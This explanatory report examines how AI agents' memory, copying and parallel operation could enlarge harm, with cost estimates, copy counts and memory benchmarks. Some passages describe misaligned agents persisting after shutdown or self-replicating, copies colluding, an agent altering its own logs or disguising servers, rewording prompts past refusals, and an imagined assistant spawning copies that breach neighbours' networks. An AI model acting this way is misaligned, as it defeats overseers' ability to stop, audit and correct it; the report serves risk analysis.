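# How memory, copying and parallel operation could enlarge the harm done by AI agents

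## The claim, and how AI agents are stored, copied and run

An AI agent is an AI model with a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many steps with little human direction. Because an agent is software, a computer can keep a record of everything it has seen, anyone with the model's file can copy it exactly, and many copies can work at once. The claim is that these three properties let an agent's error, misuse or bad goal do far more harm than one person's could. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made part of this claim, warning that agents could be a large "impact multiplier" for people who wish to cause harm.

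Memory, copying and parallel operation are all familiar from everyday use of AI. A chat assistant can reopen a months-old conversation with every word intact. Two firms that download the same published model get identical files. As for parallel operation, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, that ChatGPT sends around 4 billion messages a day, or about 46,000 a second.

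Ordinary software has had these properties for decades, so the claim can't rest on copying alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that with AI, what is copied is now a learned system that can support many tasks. A computer worm uses the same method on every machine it reaches, while an agent can read an error message and try something else.

### The parts of an agent

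The model itself is a file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The weights normally stay the same after training. They do not record what a user types, though the software around the model may store it elsewhere.

When the model runs, it works from a limited stretch of text called its context window. Kimi K3's limit is about a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but an agent working in a loop keeps producing material that might matter for the next step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes choosing what goes into the window as a craft of its own. The rest has to go into external memory, which consists of files, logs or databases outside the model that the agent can write to and read back.

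A harness is ordinary software that connects these parts and gives the model its tools, its memory and a loop in which to act. Chan and colleagues call much the same thing scaffolding. An instance is one running process of a model, with its own task and record of what it has processed.

### Starting a thousand instances

Suppose a company wants a thousand instances of one model. Roughly this happens:

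1. The company copies the weights to storage near its processors. The instructions from Google Cloud for Kimi K3 use one command to download the file and another to upload it, as with any large file.
2. Serving software reads the weights into the memory of a group of processors. Hyperstack, a cloud provider, had Kimi K3 ready eleven minutes after launch. A set-up guide for another large Chinese model, NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, allows up to about 90 minutes for a first launch.
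3. The company starts a thousand harness processes and gives each one a task, tools, access keys and an empty log.
4. Each harness sends its text (standing instructions, task, notes) to a loaded model, which returns the next stretch of text.
5. If that stretch contains a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, logs the result, adds it to the text and sends everything back. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the task ends or somebody stops it.
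6. When the text outgrows the context window, the harness cuts old material or has the model replace it with a summary.

One loaded model can run many instances at once. In vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a recipe for a widely used serving program, one set-up on eight AMD processors handles up to 128 texts at once. Eight such groups (64 processors) would be enough for a thousand instances, if the texts are short enough to fit in memory together. A single conversation can also move between chips in different parts of the world, so there is usually no one machine that holds the agent.

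When a developer keeps a model's weights private, customers don't carry out the first two steps. They pay for access and can run as many instances in parallel as their account allows, without having a copy of the weights.

### Copying the weights and copying the state

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a legal article on how to tell one AI agent from another, lists three things that "copying an agent" can mean: copying only the weights, copying the weights and the standing instructions, or copying both along with the entire conversation so far.

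An agent's weights hold the skills, habits and faults it acquired in training, while its state (its task, notes and history) is stored separately in logs and files. A thief who takes only the weights gets a capable model with no record of any job it was doing. The log of an instance halfway through a break-in contains the details of that job, including any passwords the instance wrote down, and a different model could read it and continue. The log is also far easier to steal than the weights because a million tokens of text take up only a few megabytes.

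Commercial systems already store an agent's state separately from the running process. *Scaling Managed Agents*, by Anthropic's engineers, describes one such design. The system records every event in a log outside the harness, and if the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. Anthropic built this for reliability, but it also means that an agent's work can continue after the process running it is ended.

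Two instances with the same weights can therefore have different information and act differently. For example, if two instances of one model work in a hospital and only one has a patient's allergy note in its context window, they might recommend different drugs. Instances can also have different tools and instructions. Even helpers that an agent starts for part of its task begin with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, so they get what the agent has read only if something passes it on.

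Instances of an AI agent do not automatically share what they find out. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) described thousands of identical digital agents that look at different datasets and pool what they have learned by averaging. This is a training method that a developer has to set up. Instances already at work on separate tasks instead share information through messages and common files.

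An agent also doesn't necessarily use everything it stores. Its context window may hold only a small part of a complete log, and a summary can drop a detail that a later step needs. Anthropic has found that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the context window fills.

### What a copy costs, and what running it costs

Copying an AI model costs little compared with training it. The weights of a recent DeepSeek model take up about 832 GiB, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, and those of Kimi K3 about 1.56 TB. Sending the Kimi K3 weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes around three and a half hours. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that because models are easy to duplicate, developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances.

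A copy needs processors for as long as it runs. Lambda, another cloud provider, serves Kimi K3 on 16 processors, and Hyperstack serves it on 32. Moonshot recommends at least 64, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. Hyperstack paid a discounted rate of $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. Many people who could store this model could not afford to keep it running.

Hardware therefore limits how many agents can run in parallel. Epoch AI estimated this limit for OpenAI by dividing the number of tokens its models could produce in a day by the number that would match a human working day. The result was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate is very uncertain, and it covers only tasks that the models of late 2025 could already do. Still, it suggests that a large developer's limit is very high, and that an individual's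 depends mostly on money.

Epoch AI estimates that a debugging job that takes a software engineer an hour costs $50 to $100 in pay, but only $1 to $10 in GPT-5 output if GPT-5 can do it. A thousand such jobs would cost $1,000 to $10,000 with GPT-5.

### How harm could grow

Amplification here means the increase in total harm over what one comparable human, or one instance, would cause. Whether that increase seems large can depend on the baseline. A thousand instances sending fraudulent emails look alarming compared with one fraudster, but much less so compared with the bulk-mail program the fraudster already owns. The number of copies alone is weak evidence of amplification, because useful work also depends on permissions, tools and local information.

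Harm can grow in four ways, and the simplest is through more attempts. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 1% chance per attempt, that gives 63% after a hundred attempts and more than 99.9% after a thousand. But attempts by instances with the same weights are not independent. If they all make the same wrong guess, a thousand attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. With external memory, an instance can read what has already failed and try something different.

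Many instances can also reach more victims, because each can work on a different person, company or computer. Total harm then grows roughly with the number of victims reached, as long as every instance has the access it needs. An agent that can only read a database can't directly alter customers' records, however many instances are running. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) singles out the case of an agent with a tool for transferring cryptocurrency, which can do immediate and irreversible damage.

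Instances of an agent can also fail together. Suppose a thousand instances handle payments, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day and the staff clean up. If they all fail from one shared cause, all thousand fail on about one day in a hundred and none fail on the other days. The average is ten a day in both cases, but correlated failure does extra harm when the damage grows faster than the number of failures. This can happen because the staff can handle only fifty failures, or because the instance meant to check the work has the same fault. A fault in shared weights can make many agents fail without any contact between them, unlike an error that one agent passes to the next.

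An agent's activity can also continue after any one instance stops. Stopping one process may leave a log from which another can resume, a second copy of the weights, or helper instances that the agent started earlier. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created such helpers. The most extreme case would be self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of its model and harness on another machine without human help.

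### Accident, misuse and aims nobody gave

The same thousand instances can do harm for different reasons. In an accident, the agent pursues the task it was given and makes a mistake. In misuse, it does what its user wants, and the user wants something harmful. An agent can also pursue an aim that nobody gave it, which researchers call misalignment. *How are AI agents used?* puts mistakes and misalignment under one heading, and the two may look alike to a victim. The three causes differ in what happens once the harm is discovered. Nobody resists the correction of a plain mistake, but a human misuser will look for a way around a correction, and so might an agent whose aim it would frustrate. Correlated failure therefore probably matters most for accidents, attempts and reach for misuse, and persistence for misalignment, though any of these routes can enlarge harm from any of the causes.

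Real cases may be harder to classify. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later FBI agents arrive, because the home network has been using default passwords to connect through nearby access points, including a defence contractor's. The small models that probed the neighbourhood no longer exist. The user asked for nothing illegal, so this isn't misuse. Telling whether an agent blundered or knowingly chose a forbidden method would depend on the logs, if anyone kept them.

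Evidence on the claim comes from theoretical arguments, measurements of the separate properties, controlled experiments, and incidents in 2025 and 2026. For each kind, we need to establish which property had the effect, how much it added beyond one person or one instance, and what the evidence cannot show. A theoretical argument can identify a limit that applies to people and not to software, but it can't establish how much harm that limit prevents. Measurements isolate a property but usually involve no victim. Experiments can compare one instance with many, though under conditions that somebody designed. Incidents involve real damage, but there is almost never a second run with a single instance for comparison.

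## The theoretical argument: which limits on human wrongdoers fall away

The argument compares a human wrongdoer with an AI agent, one limit at a time. In outline:

1. A person can work only so many hours a day, on one thing at a time.
2. A person forgets, and can pass on a skill only by slowly teaching it.
3. Large harms usually need accomplices, any of whom may refuse or inform.
4. Courts can punish a person, and every person dies.
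5. An AI agent escapes or loosens each of these limits.
6. So the harm an agent can do grows with the available computing power, while the harm people can do grows with the number of willing people.

Few would dispute the first four steps. Step 5 combines four claims, some much stronger than others. Step 6 also requires that computing power limits the harm before anything else does, such as access, skill or the victims' own defences.

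### Where the argument comes from

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) set out most of the theoretical argument before today's language models existed. It surveys what a "digital mind" could do that a human can't, where a digital mind is either an artificial general intelligence or an upload (a human mind that runs as software). The list includes copying, co-operation without conflicting interests, and the direct sharing of skills. Sotala noted that a human needs two or three decades before doing productive work, while a copy of a digital mind needs only hardware to run on.

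Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put more weight on ability than on numbers, describing an AI that can hack, persuade, invent and plan far better than any person. In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky assumes AIs only about as capable as skilled humans, and argues that hundreds of millions of them could still overpower civilisation if they coordinated. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack us using only the internet. His earlier Cold Takes essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) is about simulated people rather than AI agents, but it adds that software can run faster than a brain and doesn't age.

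Later work is closer to systems that exist. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan and others, 2023) treated agency as a matter of degree, which increases as developers give a system vaguer instructions, longer plans and more direct effects on the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explained why instances might collude and why threats might not deter them. Hammond and colleagues, also in 2025, were more concerned with agents that have different owners and goals. They sorted the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and only collusion involves agents working together.

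### Working hours and speed

An agent doesn't sleep or get bored. Sotala pointed out that even an uploaded human mind, which might tire as humans do, could start each shift from a copy saved while it was rested. Current agents get a similar reset when the harness replaces a crowded context window with a fresh one.

Adding instances speeds up a job only to the extent that its parts can run in parallel. Sotala cites Amdahl's law from computer science, under which a job gets faster by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) if a fraction *f* of it can run in parallel on *n* processors. Suppose a break-in takes one instance a hundred hours, and ten of those hours consist of steps that each depend on the one before. Then *f* is 0.9, so a thousand instances finish only about ten times faster, and no number of instances can finish in under ten hours.

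Sending fraudulent messages to a thousand people involves almost no such steps, so a thousand instances would do nearly a thousand times the work. Sotala argues more generally that extra processors can solve a larger problem, even if they may not solve the same problem faster. The working-hours premise is therefore strongest for harm that consists of many small, separate acts, and weaker for one large project. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

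A single instance may also work faster than a person. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes a future model that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the physical world, or the software the model interacts with, may respond too slowly for the model to benefit from this speed.

### Forgetting, and whether copies learn from each other

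External memory lets an agent reread a log word for word, although how much of the log a model then uses has to be measured. The bigger claim in the theoretical texts is that every copy can acquire whatever one copy learns. Sotala imagined self-contained skill modules that one mind could share with all the others. Hinton's version is more exact because it describes how developers already train large models.

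All the copies start with the same weights, *w*. Each copy works through different data and calculates a small change to the weights, Δ, that would have improved its answers. The training software averages the changes and gives every copy the result:

*w*(new) = *w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/*n*

Every copy now has weights shaped by all the data, though it processed only its own share. This works because the copies are identical, so each weight does the same job in every copy. Two human brains don't match up in this way, so people have to share what they learn by talking.

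Today's agents don't pool what they learn on the job in their weights, which normally stay fixed. If one of a thousand instances finds out on Tuesday that a company's help desk resets passwords over the phone, the weights of the other 999 are still the same on Wednesday. Epoch AI claimed only that AI systems would accumulate knowledge much faster than humans do if millions of digital workers could learn on the job and share the results.

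Instances can also pool what they learn in two slower ways. A developer can collect the logs and train the next version of the model on them, which takes longer but leaves the developer in control of what goes in. Or the instances can write to a common file. Nine Claude agents did roughly that in a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents posted their findings to a forum while they worked on an open-ended safety research problem, and they closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. However, the agents had around ten times the hours (if the researchers kept a forty-hour week), and the comparison doesn't isolate the forum's effect.

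Copies of a model can share far less information through text than by averaging their weights. For a model the size of Kimi K3, each round of averaging would involve something like a terabyte of data per copy, while a forum post is a few kilobytes and takes up room in the context window of every instance that reads it. A post of that size can still pass on a stolen password.

### Accomplices

Copying probably makes the most difference here. Sotala builds on the economist Mancur Olson, who showed in 1965 why large groups of self-interested people co-operate badly. Each member's contribution hardly affects the outcome, so each has a reason to leave the work to the rest, and the group has to spend effort on enforcement. Copies of one mind that shared a goal and had no interests of their own would have no reason to leave the work to each other, so they would not need enforcement.

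A criminal who recruits accomplices risks one of them going to the police. Suppose each accomplice has an independent 2% chance of informing. With fifty accomplices, the chance that nobody informs is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With two hundred, it is under 2%. The risk doesn't compound this way for fifty instances of one model with the same instructions, because if the first goes along with the plan, the others probably will too.

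Copies of a model may not share a goal. Bengio and colleagues think instances of one superintelligent AI are likely to collude if the way they are built gives them the same goals. But an instance's goal comes partly from its instructions. Two instances of a model that negotiate for a buyer and a seller have opposed tasks despite having identical weights. Even for simulated people, Karnofsky did not assume in Cold Takes that a copy would co-operate. He suggested that it might because it agreed with the purpose, expected payment, or regarded itself and the original as the same person.

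This hardly matters in misuse, because the user gives every instance the same goal and the instances only have to comply. Misaligned agents would need to arrive at compatible unwanted aims and then find a way to coordinate, which is a much larger assumption.

A rogue AI would also still need human accomplices for plans with a physical step. Bengio and colleagues expect this to remain true until robots are as dexterous and commonplace as people. Every attempt to persuade someone could leak part of the plan. They suggest the AI could reduce this risk by building trust first, or by gently nudging a person who is already choosing between two actions. Even with these precautions, anyone it hires, such as a courier, could become a witness.

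The provider is another possible check on someone who rents access to a model, because its computers process every request from every instance. A user who runs downloaded weights on private hardware avoids this check.

### Punishment and death

Deterrence works on people because they expect to suffer the consequences. Nobody can imprison a running process, and Sotala observes that the loss of one instance wouldn't seriously threaten the overall purpose of a group of copies. Digital people also wouldn't age, and Karnofsky argues in a 2021 essay that a regime of them could reprogram its own environment so that nobody inside could ever remove the ruler.

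Bengio and colleagues treat deterrence between humans and a powerful AI like deterrence between states. Two nuclear powers can keep a stable peace because an attack by either could lead to its own destruction, but if one found a way to win with near certainty, the other's threats would stop working. Similarly, the threat of shutdown restrains a self-preserving AI only while humans can carry it out, and an AI that had copied itself across many computers would be much harder to turn off. Whether current agents can copy themselves is a question for experiments. The threat of shutdown might even backfire, because an AI due for replacement would have a reason to act before it was confident of success.

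The premise is much narrower for the agents of 2026. The police can still arrest a person who misuses an agent, though fewer people will know enough to testify. An operator may take more care to prevent accidents if a court could award damages. Punishment stops working as a deterrent mainly in cases of misalignment.

Organisations already escape several of the limits on a lone wrongdoer. A company works in shifts, keeps archives and outlives its founders. Sotala discusses a similar objection from Bach (2010), who held that corporations, governments and churches are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so advanced AI would add to their power without changing its nature. Sotala replies that organisations become less efficient as they grow, and that small interest groups inside them can take over their goals. Both problems come from the difficulty of getting people to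 work together. Much of an agent's advantage over a criminal organisation, as opposed to a lone criminal, therefore depends on the accomplice premise, in addition to any gains in speed and cost.

### How many copies could run

If computing power is the remaining limit, it determines how many instances of a model can run at once. Estimates usually start with the hardware that trained the model, since its owner can put it to other uses once training ends. If this hardware performs *R* operations per second and one instance requires *r* operations per second, the number of instances it can run is *N* = *R*/*r*.

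If a model's training used 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), *R* is about 5.8 × 10^19 operations per second. If an instance needs 10^14 operations per second, *N* is about 580,000.

All three inputs are assumptions. A developer would at least know the first two for its own model. The third doesn't come from any AI system. It is one of several estimates of the processing needed to run a human-like mind, and they disagree enormously:

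| Operations per second for one instance | Where the figure comes from | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | Moravec (1998), cited by Sotala | 580 million |
| 10^14 | Bostrom (1997), cited by Sotala; Karnofsky also uses this value | 580,000 |
| 10^15 | The figure for a human brain in Epoch AI's post | 58,000 |
| 10^18 | Low end for an upload, cited by Sotala | 58 |

Language models allow a better estimate because outsiders can roughly work out how much computation each token takes. Epoch AI estimates 100 to 600 billion operations per token for GPT-5. It also estimates that humans think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is around 8 tokens a second. A GPT-5 instance producing text at that pace would need roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations per second, far below 10^14, and the same hardware could in principle run 12 million to 70 million such instances.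 In practice, chips that serve a model run well below their peak rate (Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% of it).

A model may also need more tokens than a person for the same job. This is why Epoch AI's figure of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI is a compromise between two methods. Counting a GPT-5 token as equal to a human one gives 80 million workers. Using the tokens that GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length gives 2.4 to 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000. (Epoch AI's post calls this around 500 times smaller than its estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70.)

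Karnofsky's number in Cold Takes is far larger, at several hundred million. He assumes 10^30 operations for training, 2,000 times the figure used above, because he is imagining a model built around 2036. Dividing by 10^14 operations per second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years of work by one copy. This is a total amount of work rather than a number of copies, so the same computation could run 300 million copies for a year or 3 billion for five weeks, if there were enough hardware to run them all at once.

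Forecasts for the near future mostly fall in between. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 one company will be running about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, on 6% of its computing power. The calculation uses memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its stored data, because this often limits a running model more than arithmetic does. An October 2026 Epoch AI report, also based on chip memory, estimates that chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models at once, or billions on efficient open models.

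Reported use is much smaller. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents run at once on its most-used internal platform, about a twentieth of the 580,000 in the worked example and a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million. This figure reflects current practice and is little guide to how many agents could run, because a company has customers to serve and no reason to fill its chips with internal agents.

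None of these counts applies to an agent without a data centre. Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked personal computers. He assumed that it could take over no more machines than the best malware authors of the time, that personal computers would become a hundred times more powerful, and that one mind needed 10^13 operations per second. Today's largest models would do worse, since an ordinary home computer can't hold their weights in working memory, and splitting a model across thousands of home internet connections would make it very slow.

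### Money, access and unplugging

Running copies costs money, which limits how many most wrongdoers can run. Karnofsky replies that AIs able to do skilled human work could earn the money to rent more hardware. Falling prices are a less speculative reason to think this limit may weaken. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes a chip shortage in which access to frontier models becomes more expensive and everyday users move to smaller ones. In such a shortage, a fraudster on a small budget could run many copies of a modest model or a few of a very good one.

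Cost also limits how many copies are worth running. Sotala, following the economist Robin Hanson, reasoned that copying a digital worker is profitable until keeping one more copy costs more than it earns. The same applies to theft. Once the easy victims are gone, another instance may cost more than it brings in, and the harm would then level off even if more processors were for sale.

Having the processors to run many copies doesn't give those copies access either, which is one reason the number of copies is a poor measure of capability. Sienicki and Sienicki add that parallel instances may coordinate unreliably. Karnofsky's argument avoids this objection by assuming human-level skills and coordination. For present agents, though, a figure like 580,000 is only an upper limit on how many attempts can run at once.

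Karnofsky accepts that switching off servers would make things harder for a hostile population of AIs, but he thinks they could probably find shelter anyway, for instance by recruiting people to rent servers for them or by making a company's machines appear to be doing useful work. He calls these scenarios speculative. They also assume that the AIs are already numerous, capable and united, so the possibility of switching off the servers remains a fairly strong objection if the AIs are fewer, less capable or divided.

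### Refusals that copy too

If a model refuses to help with a crime, a thousand copies of it will probably refuse as well, whereas a gang leader who approaches fifty people may find three who are willing. On this view, copying makes crime harder, at least for users who can't find a more compliant model.

A user can keep trying different wordings on one instance, with little effort or expense, and send whichever one works to all the others. The other instances have no record of the earlier refusals, although the provider may notice the pattern and close the account. The developer can also correct the model it serves, and the correction reaches every customer at once. It can't do this for weights it has published, because people who downloaded the old file can keep using it or retrain it to comply.

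### Defenders can copy too

Banks, software companies and governments can also run thousands of instances, and most of them have more money than a criminal. Computing power is fairly spread out, too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

Karnofsky considers this objection in Cold Takes under the name "balance of power". He answers that such a balance doesn't help if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against us, since the defenders' own AIs would then be on the other side. That may be right for his scenario, but it doesn't apply to a thief with a thousand ordinary instances, because the victims' agents have no reason to side with the thief.

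Bengio and colleagues also reply that attack may be easier than defence, an argument that doesn't depend on defection. In their example, a rogue AI secretly prepares and releases a contagious, lethal virus. Friendly AIs might design a vaccine candidate quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take months or years, and people would die in the meantime. Amdahl's law applies again, but in this example serial steps slow only the defenders.

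Computer security is less one-sided. A software company can have instances search a program for flaws before release, using source code that outside attackers often lack, and one repair then serves every customer. But each customer still has to install the repair, and an attacker with many instances can very quickly find those who haven't. Equal access to copies therefore leads to an equal contest only if instances can do the defenders' slowest step. Instances can find flaws, but the slowest step may be persuading a hospital to take its systems offline for an update, which they usually can't do.

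### Records

An agent's log lets it resume a job, but investigators can also use the log to reconstruct what the agent did, which puts a careless user at risk. Human conspirators forget, lie or stay silent, whereas a complete log contains every command in order.

A careful user who runs the harness on their own machine can delete the log or never keep one. Karnofsky's worry about AIs that make their servers appear to be doing normal work applies to records as well, since an agent able to alter its own log could leave a false one. Copies that the provider stores out of reach of both user and agent are much better evidence, but there may be a great many of them. A thousand instances that each fill a million-token window leave a billion tokens. At Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens per working day, one person would need about sixteen years to read them, so investigators would have to use AI models.

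## Measurements of memory: how complete AI recall is

"Perfect recall" could mean recall from an agent's weights, its context window or its external memory. Each loses information in a different way, so researchers have to test them separately.

### The weights

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the next token better. The weights don't store the training text itself, and nobody can recover most of it from them. But if a passage appears many times in the training data, as a famous quotation does, the model may learn to predict it word for word.

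*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of 200 books had been memorised by 14 models with published weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. The researchers moved a 100-token window along each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would get 50 in a row right only about 0.5% of the time.

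Most models had memorised very little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the most, but that was only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from the collection. Yet its memorised passages covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel, and given the opening few words, it generated the whole 304-page book almost verbatim. Models also differed a lot in how much of the same book they had memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size had memorised 4% and 6%.

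These results are unlikely to be lucky guesses. When Cooper and colleagues tested books published after the models' training, they recovered only copyright notices and popular quotations. But the amount recovered depended on the cue. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the preceding text given to the model was increased from 50 tokens to 800. So a model that fails to produce a passage may still have it stored.

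Commercial models can reproduce books too, despite their safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on 13 books in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their other attempts recovered 10% or less. The settings differed from model to model, so the figures can't be used to rank the four. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% reflects its refusals as well as its memory.

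Weights can also hold only a limited amount. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict one only by storing it. The stored amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). At that rate, a recent model they mention, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, could store 29 billion bits, or about one bit for every 500 tokens. It can't have kept more than a tiny fraction of that text word for word.

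Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits from a different set-up. The largest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion weights, so applying their figure to today's models is an extrapolation. At any of these capacities, a model could store far less than its whole training text.

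### The context window

The context window holds the exact text, and the model can draw on all of it for every new token. Recall can still fail because the model divides its attention among the earlier tokens and may give too little to the sentence that matters. A token's share of attention is roughly how much it affects the next token.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents, first with 32,000 tokens of text and then with 128,000. With the longer text, accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points, and most models invented more answers about things that weren't in the documents. For the model GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of invention rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), the company Chroma found in 2025 that all 18 models it tested became less accurate as the text grew from 10,000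 to 500,000 tokens.

Newer models also have this problem. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that makes decisions from a restricted set of outputs. Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% on texts of around 20,000 tokens. All three models did worst when the relevant sentence was near the middle of the text. A buyer can therefore learn from a million-token limit like Kimi K3's how much text fits, but much less about how well the model will use it.

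*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), however, argues that models lose track of a fact mostly because other statements compete with it, not because the text is long. With neutral filler around the fact, four out of five models kept 97% to 100% accuracy up to 4,000 tokens, and one small model did so up to 32,000. Adding a single sentence that gave a different value for the same item multiplied the loss of accuracy by between 9 and 110. These texts were mostly short, so length could still matter at 128,000 tokens. If competition is the main problem, agents may have trouble recalling facts from their work logs, which contain many competing statements, such as last week's password and this week's, three drafts of a plan, or a guess that a later step corrected.

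Measured human scores on these tests are hard to find, so how well people would do is uncertain. A reader would forget most of the wording of a 128,000-token text, which is about as long as a novel.

### External memory

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes external memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. In a typical system:

1. A model picks out what seems worth keeping from a conversation or a finished step, and the harness saves it as short entries.
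2. When new information arrives, the system changes or deletes the entries it replaces.
3. Later, the system searches for the entries closest in meaning to the current task and copies the best matches into the context window.

A memory file stores text exactly, but an AI system can make mistakes in saving, updating or retrieving it. If a customer moves house, the system might not save the new address, might save it but leave the old one in place, or might retrieve the old one when a parcel is due.

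Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, measured these steps separately. They wrote long conversations between 20 invented users and an assistant, averaging about 160,000 tokens per user, and marked which facts a memory system should store. They also had the assistant mention false details that the user never confirmed, to see whether the system would save those as well. Four of the commercial and research systems they tested did as follows:

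| Memory system | Facts it should have stored and did | False details it ignored | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 15% | 81% | 35% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 52% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 57% | 53% |
| MemOS | 74% | 45% | 67% |

MemOS, the system that stored the most true facts, also stored the most false ones. Several of the researchers work at MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS. A system that saves nearly everything loses fewer facts, but it cannot reliably distinguish them from passing mistakes. In every system tested, fewer than 62% of the entries were accurate.

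The researchers then padded the conversations with irrelevant chat to about a million tokens per user. Mem0 now stored only 3% of the facts it should have. MemOS's share rose to 82%, but it ignored only 29% of the false details.

These were add-on products from 2025, and GPT-4o answered the questions, so current agents may well do better. A developer can also keep the complete log instead of extracts, as Anthropic does for its managed agents, so that nothing is lost when the memory is written. The agent still has to find the right lines and use them properly once they are in its context window.

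Good answers to questions about the past don't guarantee good actions either. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) notes that the usual memory tests measure only answers. Its own test also measures whether an agent acts on the latest value after a change.

### False entries that persist

A false entry can do more damage than a missing one. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes agents that assume their stored memories are correct and act on them without checking. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) gives an arithmetic example. The agent's memory contained problems that mentioned Tuesday and involved doubling a total. When the agent then got a problem that mentioned Tuesday but asked only for the total, it answered 122, even though it had worked out that the correct answer was 61.

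Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills misreads a supplier's account number once and saves it. Every later session starts from the wrong number, and so does any other instance that uses the same file. (A planted instruction can persist in the same way and may spread between agents.) A clerk who wrote the wrong number in a ledger might remember that the invoice was smudged, but a later instance sees only the saved number, unless someone recorded the doubt along with it.

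For accidents, then, retention can enlarge harm because memory is imperfect. A person who forgets a mistaken belief at least stops acting on it.

### Joining facts about one person

An agent could be misused to collect scattered facts about a person and combine them. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who posts a screenshot showing that a conference has accepted their first paper, with the name blacked out. Another post mentions good food near campus, and the site displays the poster's city. If that city has only one university, the conference's public list of papers may be enough to work out the name.

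The researchers built an agent to do this kind of work and tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists. It started with each person's name and employer, then searched the web, keeping a running list of facts that it added to, corrected and used to choose the next search. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, for under $3. Human experts found about 15 facts per person, all correct.

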